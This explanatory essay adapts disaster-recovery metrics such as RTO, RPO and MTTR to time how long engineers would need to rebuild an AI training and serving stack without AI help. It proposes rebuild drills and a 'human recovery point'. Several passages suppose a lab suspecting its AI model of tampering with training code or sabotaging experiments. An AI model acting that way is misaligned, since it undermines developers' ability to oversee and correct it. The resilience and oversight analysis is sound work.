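# Measuring how long people would need to rebuild an AI system without AI help: adapting RTO, RPO and MTTR

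## What do recovery metrics measure, and why apply them to AI systems?

Disaster recovery planners, who prepare to restore failed computer systems, rely on a few measures of time. The recovery time objective (RTO) limits how long a system may stay down. The recovery point objective (RPO) limits how much recent data an organisation may lose, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) records how long repairs have taken on average. Organisations apply these measures to payroll systems, databases and websites. With some changes, they could also apply them to the systems that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, to measure how long people would need to rebuild such a system without AI help. No one appears to have published a way to measure this, so an adaptation has to start from the ordinary definitions.

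### Targets for an outage

The usual reference for recovery metrics is *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for government agencies and which many private firms also follow. The guide considers an organisation's processes first, then the resources they need. The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the total outage that the owner of a process, such as paying suppliers, will accept after considering all the consequences. The recovery time objective (RTO) applies to a resource that the process needs, such as a server, and is the longest that the resource can stay unavailable before the effect on whatever depends on it becomes unacceptable.

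The RPO is the point in time before an outage to which data must be recoverable. If a backup runs at midnight and the system fails at noon, the team loses twelve hours of entries, however quickly it restores the system. A team can therefore meet its RTO but miss its RPO, for example by restoring a system within an hour but with last month's data.

The RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD, because the MTD also includes the time staff need to process the work that piled up during the outage. Swanson and colleagues' template gives paying a vendor's invoice an MTD of 72 hours, an RTO of 48 hours and an RPO of 12 hours. Suppose the payment system fails at 9 a.m. on Monday. The restored data must include everything entered up to 9 p.m. on Sunday, and the system must be running again by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. Staff then have 24 hours to re-enter the lost invoices and clear the backlog before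 the MTD expires on Thursday morning.

A larger example in the same guide, also with notional numbers, has four processes sharing one system. Invoice processing can stop for 72 hours, budgeting and answering inquiries for 36 hours each, and report preparation for only 30, because the press would notice. The RTOs are 12 hours for the application server, 24 for the web server, 30 for the database server and 36 for the desktop computers. Because the RTO must be shorter than the MTD, report preparation can safely depend only on the application and web servers, and only invoice processing can safely depend on the desktop computers. A component's RTO must therefore be shorter than the shortest MTD among the processes that rely on it.

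(The guide's list of frequently asked questions expands MTD as "mean tolerable downtime". This looks like a slip, and it matters, since half of all outages could exceed a mean.)

### Records of what happened

People decide the MTD, the RTO and the RPO before anything breaks, so these figures are not evidence that anyone can meet them. An organisation that has never attempted a rebuild can set an RTO of 48 hours without knowing whether the rebuild would take 48 days. *Process Mapping Synergy Gains From BCP and DR*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, lists "recovery time capability" separately from the recovery time objective. NIST's guide is inconsistent about whether the RPO describes a capability or a requirement. The main text defines it as the point to which data "can be recovered", while the template defines it as the point to which data "must be recovered".

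Mean time to repair (MTTR), a metric from reliability engineering, is the average time from failure to repair over a set of past incidents. People also read the R as "recovery" or "resolution", and some start the clock when an engineer begins work instead of when the system fails. Suppose a server fails at 02:00, an engineer starts work at 03:00 and replaces the faulty part by 05:00, users have a working service at 06:00, and the team removes the underlying cause at 14:00 the next day. Measured from the failure, repair takes 3 hours, recovery takes 4 and resolution takes 36. Each figure is an hour shorter if the clock starts when the engineer begins work.

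| Reading | Clock runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on repair | 03:00 to 05:00 | 2 hours |
| Failure to repair | 02:00 to 05:00 | 3 hours |
| Recovery | 02:00 to 06:00 | 4 hours |
| Resolution | 02:00 to 14:00 next day | 36 hours |

The largest figure is eighteen times the smallest, even though the people in this example work at the same speed in every row. Two organisations learn very little from comparing their MTTRs unless they also compare when they start and stop timing. Measuring from failure to repair fits the usual definition. Even then, the average can be well below the RTO while a single bad outage exceeds it, which is one of several statistical objections to MTTR.

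Engineers combine MTTR with the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average running time from one repair to the next breakdown, to get the share of time for which a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A system that runs for 720 hours (30 days) between failures and takes 8 hours to repair has an availability of 720 / 728, or 98.9%. A system that runs for ten years (87,600 hours) and then needs 973 hours of repair, about 40 days, has an availability of 87,600 / 88,573, which is also 98.9%. Customers would put up with an 8-hour outage but might not survive a 40-day one. Availability is a sensible summary of frequent small faults, but it is close to useless for a rare and very long rebuild, because a long enough gap between failures keeps availability high for almost any rebuild time.

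### Recovery, reconstitution and starting from nothing

NIST uses "reconstitution" for the stage after recovery, although in everyday English reconstituting a system means building it again. Swanson and colleagues divide the response to an outage into three phases. In the first, staff activate the plan, notify the people they need and assess the damage. In the second, recovery, teams restore the system's capabilities at the original site or elsewhere. By the end of recovery, the system can perform the functions named in the plan, though it may perform only the high-priority ones, and people may do some of the work by hand.

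In reconstitution, the third phase, the team checks that the data are complete up to the last backup and that every function works. It may run the system at two sites at once until it trusts the recovered copy. Then it declares the recovery over, takes a new full backup and writes up what went wrong. In *NIST SP 800-34, Revision 1*, a set of slides about the guide, Swanson calls the declaration a key addition to the process, because it marks the end of the recovery and so determines whether the team met its RTO and RPO.

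Other organisations end the RTO sooner. At Ohio State University, it ends when staff hand the working system back to its users for data validation, so it doesn't include the time spent checking. Each system's RTO also excludes the time needed to restore the things it depends on, such as the network. The excluded work may take an afternoon for a payroll database but could take much longer for an AI model, because a badly rebuilt model may still answer every question fluently, and only extensive testing will reveal that its answers have got worse.

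Most recovery plans also assume that something survives, such as a backup, a spare site or a duplicate system already running. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes a harsher case called clean-slate recovery, in which the team restores functions from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them. Switching to a running duplicate (a hot standby) or restoring a few selected files does not count. Excluding the hot standby makes sense because MITRE has destructive malware in mind, and whatever ruined the main system may have ruined the duplicate too. Swanson and colleagues similarly note that systems relying on duplication for near-perfect availability still need a separate backup, because corrupted data can spread through all the copies. Of the established ideas in disaster recovery, clean-slate recovery is the closest to rebuilding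 an AI system by human effort.

### What there is to rebuild

An AI model that answers questions or writes code depends on several layers of software and data, called the AI stack. In data preparation, engineers gather text, images and code, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. The training code spreads the learning over thousands of chips and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. At first the model only continues a piece of text, so post-training uses example answers and rewards for good ones to train it to follow instructions. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Serving software loads the finished weights onto machines and handles users' requests. These layers can fail separately. A company that lost its training code but still had its weights could keep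 answering customers for months without being able to make the next model or properly repair the current one.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, instead divide the work by activity: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. People, and increasingly AI, carry out these activities in every layer of the stack.

### Why the human rebuild time matters now

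AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company statements collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Earlier in 2026, Chan and colleagues had cited a figure of 50% for Google, from its parent company Alphabet. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborates in more than 90% of it. On the scale used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding it.

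These numbers measure how much the companies use AI, which is not quite the same as how much they need it. The share of new code written by AI excludes existing code, and it gives a line in a test script the same weight as a line of core training code. Engineers who read and understood everything the AI wrote might be able to rewrite it themselves, only more slowly, but the figures don't measure how common such engineers are.

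Bodkin and colleagues quote discouraging remarks from three people inside the companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said there was no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced, and thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Three remarks are weak evidence about whole workforces, and people tend to post about the striking days, but a company would call on people like these for a rebuild.

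Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity, the role of AI in development, its ability to oversee and intervene in what AI agents do, and the resources the agents use. OpenAI has reported on productivity, the pace of experiments, researchers' use of coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need a person to step in. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits in which staff explain their work without AI help, reviewed these metrics and found that none of them measures staff understanding. The rate of human intervention comes closest, but it counts someone who spots an error in the code the same as someone who only sees that the output is wrong and asks the AI to try again. Neither company has said what level of any of these metrics would trigger a limit.

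The concern has a plausible mechanism. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation could reduce researchers' hands-on involvement, and that people could then lose the detailed, practical knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to find errors. They also describe possible effects in the opposite direction, such as automation freeing researchers to spend more time on oversight. One of their proposed metrics is a review of past defects, which would record how long each took to discover. It would not record how long each took to repair, and a team that has found a fault may still be unable to fix it without AI help.

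Disaster-recovery planners already prepare for outages that take away something recovery staff rely on. NIST's bulletin *Contingency Planning for Information Systems* (2010) advises training staff until they can do their jobs without the planning document, in case they can't get to it in the first few hours. AI is a much bigger aid than a planning document, and engineers could lose that help in two ways. If the serving layer fails, the model they would normally ask for help may itself be down. Or the model may still be running, but the company suspects it of having introduced faults or sabotaged experiments, in which case asking it to repair the code makes little sense.

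How long would an unassisted team (one that may not use AI tools during the work) need to restore the system if AI help were unavailable or people could not trust it?

A company in trouble would often borrow a competitor's model or bring back an older one of its own, and the outage would then be much shorter than the unassisted time. But a borrowed model is a hot standby, which MITRE leaves out of clean-slate recovery, and it helps only if the same trouble has not affected it. An older model may have written much of the code now under suspicion. A competitor's model would need access to the company's most closely guarded software when the company is least sure what is wrong with it.

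## How must the metrics change when people have to rebuild an AI system?

There is no published standard for timing how long people take to rebuild an AI system without AI help. The nearest proposal is *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about chemical plants where AI helps to choose settings such as temperature and pressure. The post proposes that plants prove they can run for 72 hours without AI. Each plant would also set a target time for reaching safe manual control, such as 30 minutes to hold a unit stable by hand, and test it in drills. But the operators would only have to run a plant that already exists, not build a new one.

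Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, score the risks of automating a particular role at a bank. One part of the score depends on whether a manual fallback exists and how much downtime the bank can tolerate. Their example of a loan-approval role has no manual fallback, yet its resilience risk is about 0.61, below their protocol's 0.70 threshold for keeping a person in the role. The inputs come from answers on a form rather than from timed recoveries.

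Some software developers already treat MTTR as a warning sign. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources about developers losing their understanding of AI-written code. A few of these sources suggest that repairs will take longer as understanding fades. They may, but an ordinary MTTR includes repairs that people make with AI help, so it could keep falling while their ability to repair anything alone gets worse.

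Two other papers contain useful ideas. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses "AI-off" periods to measure unaided performance, though only in a simulation. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) applies the RTO to AI agents that recover from a failed software tool, often within seconds and with no people involved.

The adapted measures below are proposals, and the numbers in their examples are invented unless they come from a named source.

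### A target time and its clock

In a rebuild drill, a team working without AI help restores a component or a whole stack to a stated standard while someone times the work. The time to reconstitute runs from the start of the drill until the rebuilt system passes an acceptance test that the lab chose beforehand. The RTO becomes the target for that time. The target means little unless the lab also specifies when the clock starts, what the team receives, what it may not use and what stops the clock.

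NIST's guide gives two different starting points for the RTO. In the main text, Swanson and colleagues measure it by how long a resource is unavailable. Their glossary counts only time "in the recovery phase", which comes after notification and damage assessment. For a crashed server, the difference might be an hour. But if a lab suspects that an AI agent has tampered with its training code, working out which files to trust could take weeks, and people may find this the hardest part to do without AI. Measurement should therefore start when the team learns that it has something to rebuild, before any diagnosis.

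Advance notice can also distort the result. Preparation for Stanford University IT's *Annual Disaster Recovery Exercise* begins months ahead and includes planning meetings and documentation reviews. This suits a university rehearsing how its teams coordinate, but in a rebuild drill, engineers could spend those months rereading the training code, and the measured time would not include that work. The team can know roughly when the drill will happen, but it shouldn't know which component will fail or see the materials early.

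The lab should also log the date and hour of every step, because the number of working days a long computer job takes depends on when it starts. A 60-hour training job that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday finishes at 6 a.m. on Monday and uses no working days. If it starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, it uses three.

Before the drill, the lab lists everything that survives the imagined failure. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* gives a similar list for a chemical plant, where operators keep their control screens, hardwired alarms, shutdown procedures and maintenance logs, but lose the AI's suggested settings, its sorting of alarms and its work instructions. An AI lab's list would cover code, data, weights, documents, chips and the colleagues the team may phone. Documents that an AI wrote before the failure would survive a real outage, so the team should normally keep them, unless the lab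 no longer trusts the AI that wrote them.

The team may use compilers, debuggers and ordinary test programs, but not chatbots, coding agents or AI code review. The rules must also cover web search. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment in which people programmed with and without a chatbot. When working without it, they could still use search engines and forums. Many search engines now put AI-written answers above the results, so the organisers of a drill would have to switch these off or give the team saved copies of the reference pages. The researchers also recorded participants' screens, which is a simple way to check that people follow the rules.

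The rules have to allow some use of AI, because some parts of the stack are AI models. Data preparation often uses a small model to filter text, and post-training often uses one model to grade another's answers. The team should be free to run such a model for its usual job if the model survived the failure or the team rebuilt it, but nobody may ask it how to do the rebuild.

Ohio State stops the RTO clock before users validate the data, while Stanford University IT includes technical recovery, validation and business testing in the RTO. *DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, gives verification a separate allowance called work recovery time, which comes after the RTO but within the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD).

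The measured rebuild time should include verification, because a badly rebuilt system can still give fluent answers. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls a related problem silent degradation: a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, and monitoring designed to catch outages reports a healthy service. Shelby recommends defining in advance how bad the output must get before the service counts as failed. An acceptance test applies the same idea to a rebuild. *Rebuilding AI after a cyber event will be a massive operational challenge*, an article from the professional services firm MHA, mentions business-interruption insurance claims involving AI systems that could not return to their earlier standard.

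The clock should keep running when a rebuild fails the acceptance test, and the team should get only a few attempts, because a noisy test can pass a substandard rebuild by chance. If such a rebuild passes one time in ten and attempts are independent, a team allowed five attempts has a 41% chance of getting it through (1 − 0.9⁵).

### An example stack

Imagine a lab whose AI stack has five layers, with one component in each. Its commercial models take months to train, so its drills use a small model that the same stack can train in 60 hours. Before the drill, the lab saves the original system's results on each test for comparison.

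| Component | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Makes the same keep-or-discard decision as the original on 98% of unseen documents |
| Training code | The small model's prediction error is within 1% of the original's, and training can resume after an interruption |
| Post-training | The model scores within 2 points of the original on hidden questions |
| Evaluation | Identifies at least 9 of 10 stored models that have known faults |
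| Serving | Handles a recorded day of requests at normal speed, with answers as good as the original's |

The lab limits each drill to 30 working days, or six weeks. If a team hasn't passed by then, it stops, and the lab records its time as censored, meaning only that the true time is longer than 30 days. A scoring rule can still give the team credit for the components it finished. The target shouldn't be longer than the limit. If the target were 40 days, the lab couldn't tell whether a team that stopped at 30 would have met it.

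Using a small model makes the drill affordable, but the drill won't reveal faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks. A team could pass every test in the table and still struggle to train a model of commercial size.

### Observed drill times

Most labs have no past unassisted rebuilds to calculate an MTTR from, so they would have to get their times from drills. *Break Stuff on Purpose*, from the messaging company Slack, describes how engineers filled the disks of a development cluster until it failed, then followed their new written instructions to rebuild it. The rebuild worked but took longer than their goal. A lab should likewise record the target and the observed time separately. It should also keep the time from every drill, since it might manage only a handful of full rebuilds a year, and a mean of three or four times would hide most of the variation between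 them.

Each time is more useful if the lab splits it into five parts. During diagnosis, the team finds out what is missing, broken or untrustworthy. Relearning is the time people spend understanding the surviving code and methods well enough to change them. Building includes writing code, preparing data and fixing faults. Waiting for compute is the time when people can do nothing else until chips are free or a job finishes. Verification covers the team's own checks and the acceptance test. Engineers often switch between these activities within an hour, so an observer could ask each person every half hour which one they are doing. This method is crude, but better than asking them to remember what they did six weeks later.

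Heavy use of AI is most likely to lengthen relearning. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) defines comprehension debt as the time people will later need to understand code before they can safely change it, so a drill would measure part of that debt directly. A developer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation, 24 times as long, once nobody understands the system. This example is one developer's illustration and not a measurement.

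Oertel and colleagues measured something like relearning on a very small scale. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot. They also read the description of a third program without writing it. The researchers then planted four errors in each of a participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third. They estimated that finding an error took 32.5 seconds in code the participant had written alone, 41.6 seconds in code written with the chatbot and 87.2 seconds in unseen code.

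A lab can't use these figures to estimate how many days its engineers would need to relearn a training codebase. Each program was a single method, participants searched for the errors in the same session, and the chatbot was a small model, far weaker than the agents that labs use now. The design is still useful because planted errors let researchers measure the time people take to understand code separately from the time they take to write it, and a lab could plant errors in a drill.

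A team can shorten its verification time by being less suspicious. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers staff who must review changes themselves when an automated checker is down. For the most exposed organisation in the paper, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors that staff catch at the start of the interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%. Investigating the extra false alarms takes time, so a team in a hurry could raise fewer alarms and miss more faults. A short verification time is therefore a good sign only if the acceptance test is hard to pass.

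### Elapsed time, person-hours and waiting

Suppose four engineers working 8 hours a day rebuild the training code in 24 working days. They spend 6 of those days waiting for compute and do other work in the meantime, so the rebuild takes 4 × 18 × 8 = 576 person-hours. The lab considers doubling either the team or the team's share of chips.

| | Four people | Eight people | Four people, twice the chips |
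|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Relearning | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Building | 10 days | 6 days | 10 days |
| Waiting for compute | 6 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| Verification | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| **Elapsed time** | **24 days** | **20 days** | **21 days** |
| **Person-hours** | **576** | **896** | **576** |

Doubling the team cuts elapsed time by 17% but raises person-hours by 56%. Relearning takes as long as before, because the four newcomers have to read the same code as everyone else. Building time falls by less than half, because eight people need more coordination than four. The extra chips save almost as much time as the extra people and need no additional labour.

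A lab that recorded only elapsed time could report an improvement after adding staff or buying chips, even if its engineers understood the system no better. Recording only person-hours would hide a long wait for compute. That wait could be much longer in a real disaster. Swanson and colleagues warn that buying equipment only when it is needed can add significant time to a recovery, and that a widespread disaster can delay deliveries. So the lab should record elapsed time, person-hours and waiting time separately, along with how many chips the team had.

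The five-part split can also show changes that cancel out in the total. If faster chips cut the wait from 6 days to 3 over a year while relearning grew from 3 days to 6, the four engineers would still take 24 days.

### The human recovery point

An AI stack needs two measures in place of the single RPO. The first is the usual RPO, which here covers code and training progress as well as data. The interval between checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) limits how much training progress a failure can destroy.

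The other is the human recovery point, the most recent version of a system that unassisted people can get working again. Suppose the example stack fails in December and every file survives. An unassisted team can restore the May version but not the December one, because AI agents rewrote most of the training code over the summer and nobody on the team understands the new code. The lab has lost nothing by the usual RPO, but in practice it has lost seven months of development, at least until it can use AI again.

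*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, describes how such a gap might arise. Teams accepted working code before they could explain it. When something broke, some asked an AI to fix it and then reran their tests. Each such repair produces a newer version of the system but leaves the human recovery point unchanged.

The human recovery point depends on the team as well as the files. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) attributes the problem to gaps in a team's shared understanding that build up over time. One engineer who understands the December code might be enough to move the recovery point forward to December. If that engineer resigned, it could move back to May even if no files changed.

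When every file survives, a team could copy the December version onto new machines and start it without understanding any of it, so getting a version working must include a repair. The lab could plant faults before it hands over the files, or delete one part and ask the team to replace it.

The answer also depends on how long the team has. People who can't repair the December version in 30 days might manage it in 90, so the lab should report the version and the time limit together, for example "May, within 30 working days".

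If the May version passes and the December one fails, the lab can test a version midway between them and keep halving the remaining range. Three more drills will identify the newest monthly version that people can restore. This assumes that older versions are always easier to restore, which may be false if an old version needs discontinued chips or if the people who wrote it have left. Each drill would also need a new team, because the previous team will have learned a lot about the code.

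A source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues uses the term "cognitive meltdown" for a state in which no human can understand how a system works in any reasonable amount of time. A lab in that state might have a human recovery point that is years old or, in the worst case, none at all.

### What the lab has lost

Rebuild time depends heavily on what the lab loses besides AI help. The lab might lose its files, the staff who knew the system, or nothing else.

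| Loss | What the team starts with | Where the time probably goes |
|---|---|---|
| Files and AI help | People who know the system, and published research | Building and waiting for compute |
| Expert staff and AI help | All the files, and engineers who are new to them | Diagnosis and relearning |
| Only AI help | All the files and the usual staff | Relearning the AI-written parts, and verification |

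If the files are gone, the team has to work largely from memory, and people may remember less of what AI wrote for them. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants said that remembering the original led them to 59.3% of the errors they found in code they had written alone, compared with 34.3% of those they found in code written with the chatbot.

A team that loses its experts is like the participants who read code they hadn't seen before. They took 2.7 times as long to find each error as they did in their own code, and 12.7% of the places they marked as errors were fine, compared with 2.4% in their own code. Swanson and colleagues advise planners to allow for staff being unavailable and to consider people from another location, or contractors, as substitutes. A drill for this case should use such substitutes. If the lab picks its best engineers from the team that wrote the code,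 the drill won't measure how long rebuilding takes without the experts.

Losing only AI help was the mildest case in the experiment, where finding an error took 28% longer in chatbot-assisted code than in self-written code. But the participants had prompted for that code minutes earlier, one method at a time. An engineer who approved thousands of lines from an agent months ago may be more like the participants who worked with code they had never seen. Normal development speed is also a poor guide to how long building would take without AI. Oertel and colleagues estimated that programming took 91% longer without a chatbot, even though the chatbot was a weak one.

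In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), recovery time rises from 28.0 to 77.8 time units, a factor of 2.8, when the capability that people retain falls from 0.25 to 0.01 on the model's scale. The units aren't days and the result depends on the model's assumptions, so it can't predict a lab's rebuild time. But it suggests that a drill with experienced staff could be a poor guide to how long a rebuild would take without them.

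For these reasons, a lab should give each case its own score. Suppose a team rebuilds the example stack in 14 days when it loses only AI help and in 22 days when it also loses its files, while a team without the experts still hasn't finished after 30 days. An average of these results would not be meaningful, partly because the last one is only a lower limit. The cases also need different remedies. Better backups help with lost files, and spreading knowledge across more people helps when experts leave. Neither helps much when engineers have stopped practising without AI.

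Measuring three scores costs about three times as much as measuring one, and a single number would be easier to publish. A reasonable compromise is for every round to include the case where only AI help is missing, since that case best isolates dependence on AI, and to run the others less often. If the lab suspects sabotage, it should use the case that matches what it can still trust, because files that are too risky to run are little better than lost ones.

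### Restoring and rediscovering

Ordinary recovery follows a written procedure to return a system to a known state. Swanson and colleagues say recovery plans should include every step, and their sample procedure for restoring a file from tape has six steps, from identifying the file to telling the team leader that it has been restored. Someone who has never seen the system could follow this procedure and estimate fairly well how long it would take.

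A team rebuilding an AI stack may have no such procedure for some of the work. Suppose the lab has lost its record of the settings that keep training stable, and the team has to find them again by experiment. If each 60-hour run has a one-in-four chance of success and the team does one run at a time, it will need four runs on average, or 10 days of computing. Even if the engineers make no mistakes, there is a 10% chance that they will need more than eight runs, or more than 20 days.

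Despite this difference, a lab can time a search as easily as a checklist. It can also still set an RTO, but the target is a weaker commitment, because missing it once might show a lack of skill or just a bad run of experiments. The usual RPO still works for files. MTTR is affected most, because a few very long searches can dominate the mean and some teams will never finish.

What counts as a known state has to change as well. A retrained model will have different weights from the lost one, even if it is just as good, so the team can't prove success by comparing files. The team has to test what the system does instead. This also lets them build something simpler than the original, which would probably be sensible in an emergency.

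Repeating a drill also makes rediscovery harder to measure. When Slack's engineers follow the same instructions again and get faster, they are better prepared for a real outage. A team that has rediscovered the training settings, however, already knows them the next time, so a second drill would mostly test its memory. That knowledge makes the lab more resilient, but the second drill's rebuild time can't fairly be compared with the first's. To keep measuring rediscovery, the lab has to find new people for each drill or remove something different.

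## What do repair times from AI training runs already show?

Several AI developers have published how often their training runs break and how quickly they restart. Large runs break often because training links thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, in one job. Each chip waits for the others, so a single faulty chip can stop the whole run.

### Interruptions and effective training time

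*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 stops for planned work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three stops needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest.

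On these figures, something interrupted the job every 2.8 hours on average. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures, but that number matches the average time between all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Hardware problems alone interrupted the job about every 4 hours.

Developers usually summarise such a run by its effective training time ratio (ETTR), the share of elapsed time that goes into useful training. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on saving training progress, gives it as a formula:

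ETTR = training time / (training time + checkpoint time + recovery time)

Checkpoint time is how long training pauses to save its progress. Recovery time should include the time spent redoing any work lost in the failure, because otherwise the same training is counted twice.

Meta's ETTR for Llama 3 was above 90%. Failures took up 56% of the training time for an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, according to an overview cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). ByteDance reached an ETTR of up to 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. In the most favourable simulated case, the newer recovery system *Leto* (2026) keeps ETTR at 95–96% even with a failure every ten minutes.

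Most of this improvement probably comes from better software, and we can learn almost nothing about the people from the ratio. Suppose automation restarted the Llama 3 job in 12 minutes 463 times, and people took 12 hours each of the other three times. The mean recovery would take 17 minutes and the ETTR would be 90.1%. If people had also taken 12 minutes, the mean would be 12 minutes and the ETTR 92.8%. Both results fit Meta's "higher than 90%", and Meta gave no durations for the three manual cases.

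ByteDance's system can recover a job before anyone understands the fault. It first removes machines that look faulty and restarts the job. If its tests find nothing wrong, it tries again, and if that fails, it undoes recent code changes. As a last resort, it reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines to find the bad one. In the three-month job, removing machines and restarting resolved 128 of 175 incidents.

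Wan and colleagues designed their system to prioritize isolating faulty machines quickly over diagnosing them exactly. It may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle would waste far more capacity. In one case, it replaced six machines and restarted training. Engineers then needed several more days of background tests to find defective cores in two of the six. The ETTR excludes this diagnosis time, which a rebuild drill would count.

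This restart system is mostly conventional software, so a team without AI help could keep using it if it survived. If the code were lost, the team would have to rewrite roughly 40,000 lines, by the paper's line counts, or restart jobs by hand. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes developers manually submitting a new job to the queue after every error. This is a form of human recovery, but it takes very little knowledge of the system.

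### The checkpoint interval as an RPO

The interval between checkpoints works as the RPO for training progress. A lab can calculate the interval that wastes the least time, whereas a payroll department has to judge how much data it can tolerate losing.

Let C be the time to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. The share of time wasted is roughly

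waste ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the share of each interval that goes on saving. The second is the lost work: a failure arrives once every M on average, typically halfway through an interval, and destroys T/2. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Waste is lowest where its slope is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T ≈ √(2CM)

*Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (2012) credits this result to Young, and a variant that includes recovery time to Daly. At the best interval, saving wastes as much time as lost work does, according to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013). If a save takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes.

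| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The formula is an approximation that works when saves and recoveries are short compared with the time between failures. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) gives two refinements that include recovery time. With a ten-minute recovery, the best interval in this example is 18.4 minutes under one refinement and 20.5 under the other, so the choice of formula hardly matters here.

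Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the formula to a real run on a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs. A save took about 18 seconds and the run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average, so the best interval between saves was 44.9 minutes. The actual interval was 133.5 minutes, three times as long, but this raised the share of time wasted only from about 1.3% to 2.2%.

Larger jobs fail more often and need shorter intervals between saves. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs, and Lablup cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. If each save takes one minute, the best interval falls from 31 minutes for the smaller job to 8 minutes for the larger one, and the share of time wasted rises from 6% to about 26%. Developers have therefore worked to reduce the overhead of saving. ByteDance's system saves after every training step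 and loses less than 0.9% of its training efficiency. *PHOENIX* (2026), which avoids restarting the whole job, resumes in about 30 seconds. An ordinary restart takes 150 seconds, and the job must then repeat the lost work, which came to about 82 minutes in the worse of two simulated failures.

An RPO of one training step is impressive engineering, but a checkpoint doesn't preserve anyone's understanding of the code. The human recovery point, meaning the last version of the code that people understood, could still be months old.

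### Faults that people had to diagnose

Repairs take much longer when the cause of a fault isn't obvious. At ByteDance, the average time from locating a fault to restarting the job was 10 seconds for a GPU memory error and 93 seconds for an error in CUDA, the software layer that runs programs on the GPUs. When the calculations produced invalid numbers, the average was 71 minutes and the longest took two hours. Before the company automated more of this work, engineers spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one job that had silently stopped making progress. Another fault, in which a GPU occasionally calculated wrong answers, took more than eight hours of testing to trace.

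Lablup reports a median downtime of 1.9 hours for four automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for 17 manual ones. The manual times ranged from 0 to 53 hours, partly because some failures happened at night or on weekends. A 53-hour outage could therefore include a short repair and a long wait for someone to start it.

The two groups also faced different faults. Lablup found 12 series of automatic retries, eight of which failed, mostly because of software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix. One series failed 30 times in a row. People had to fix the faults that the retries didn't. Lablup says that a series of retries was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as a manual start, but a series contains several attempts. About 7% of individual retries succeeded (4 of 61), compared with 12.5% of manual starts. The engineers were also free to use AI, so even the 3.3 hours can't be treated as an unassisted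 time.

Serving faults can last for weeks because the system keeps answering. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output, and the third, in a compiler, affected how the model chose its next word. At first the problem looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

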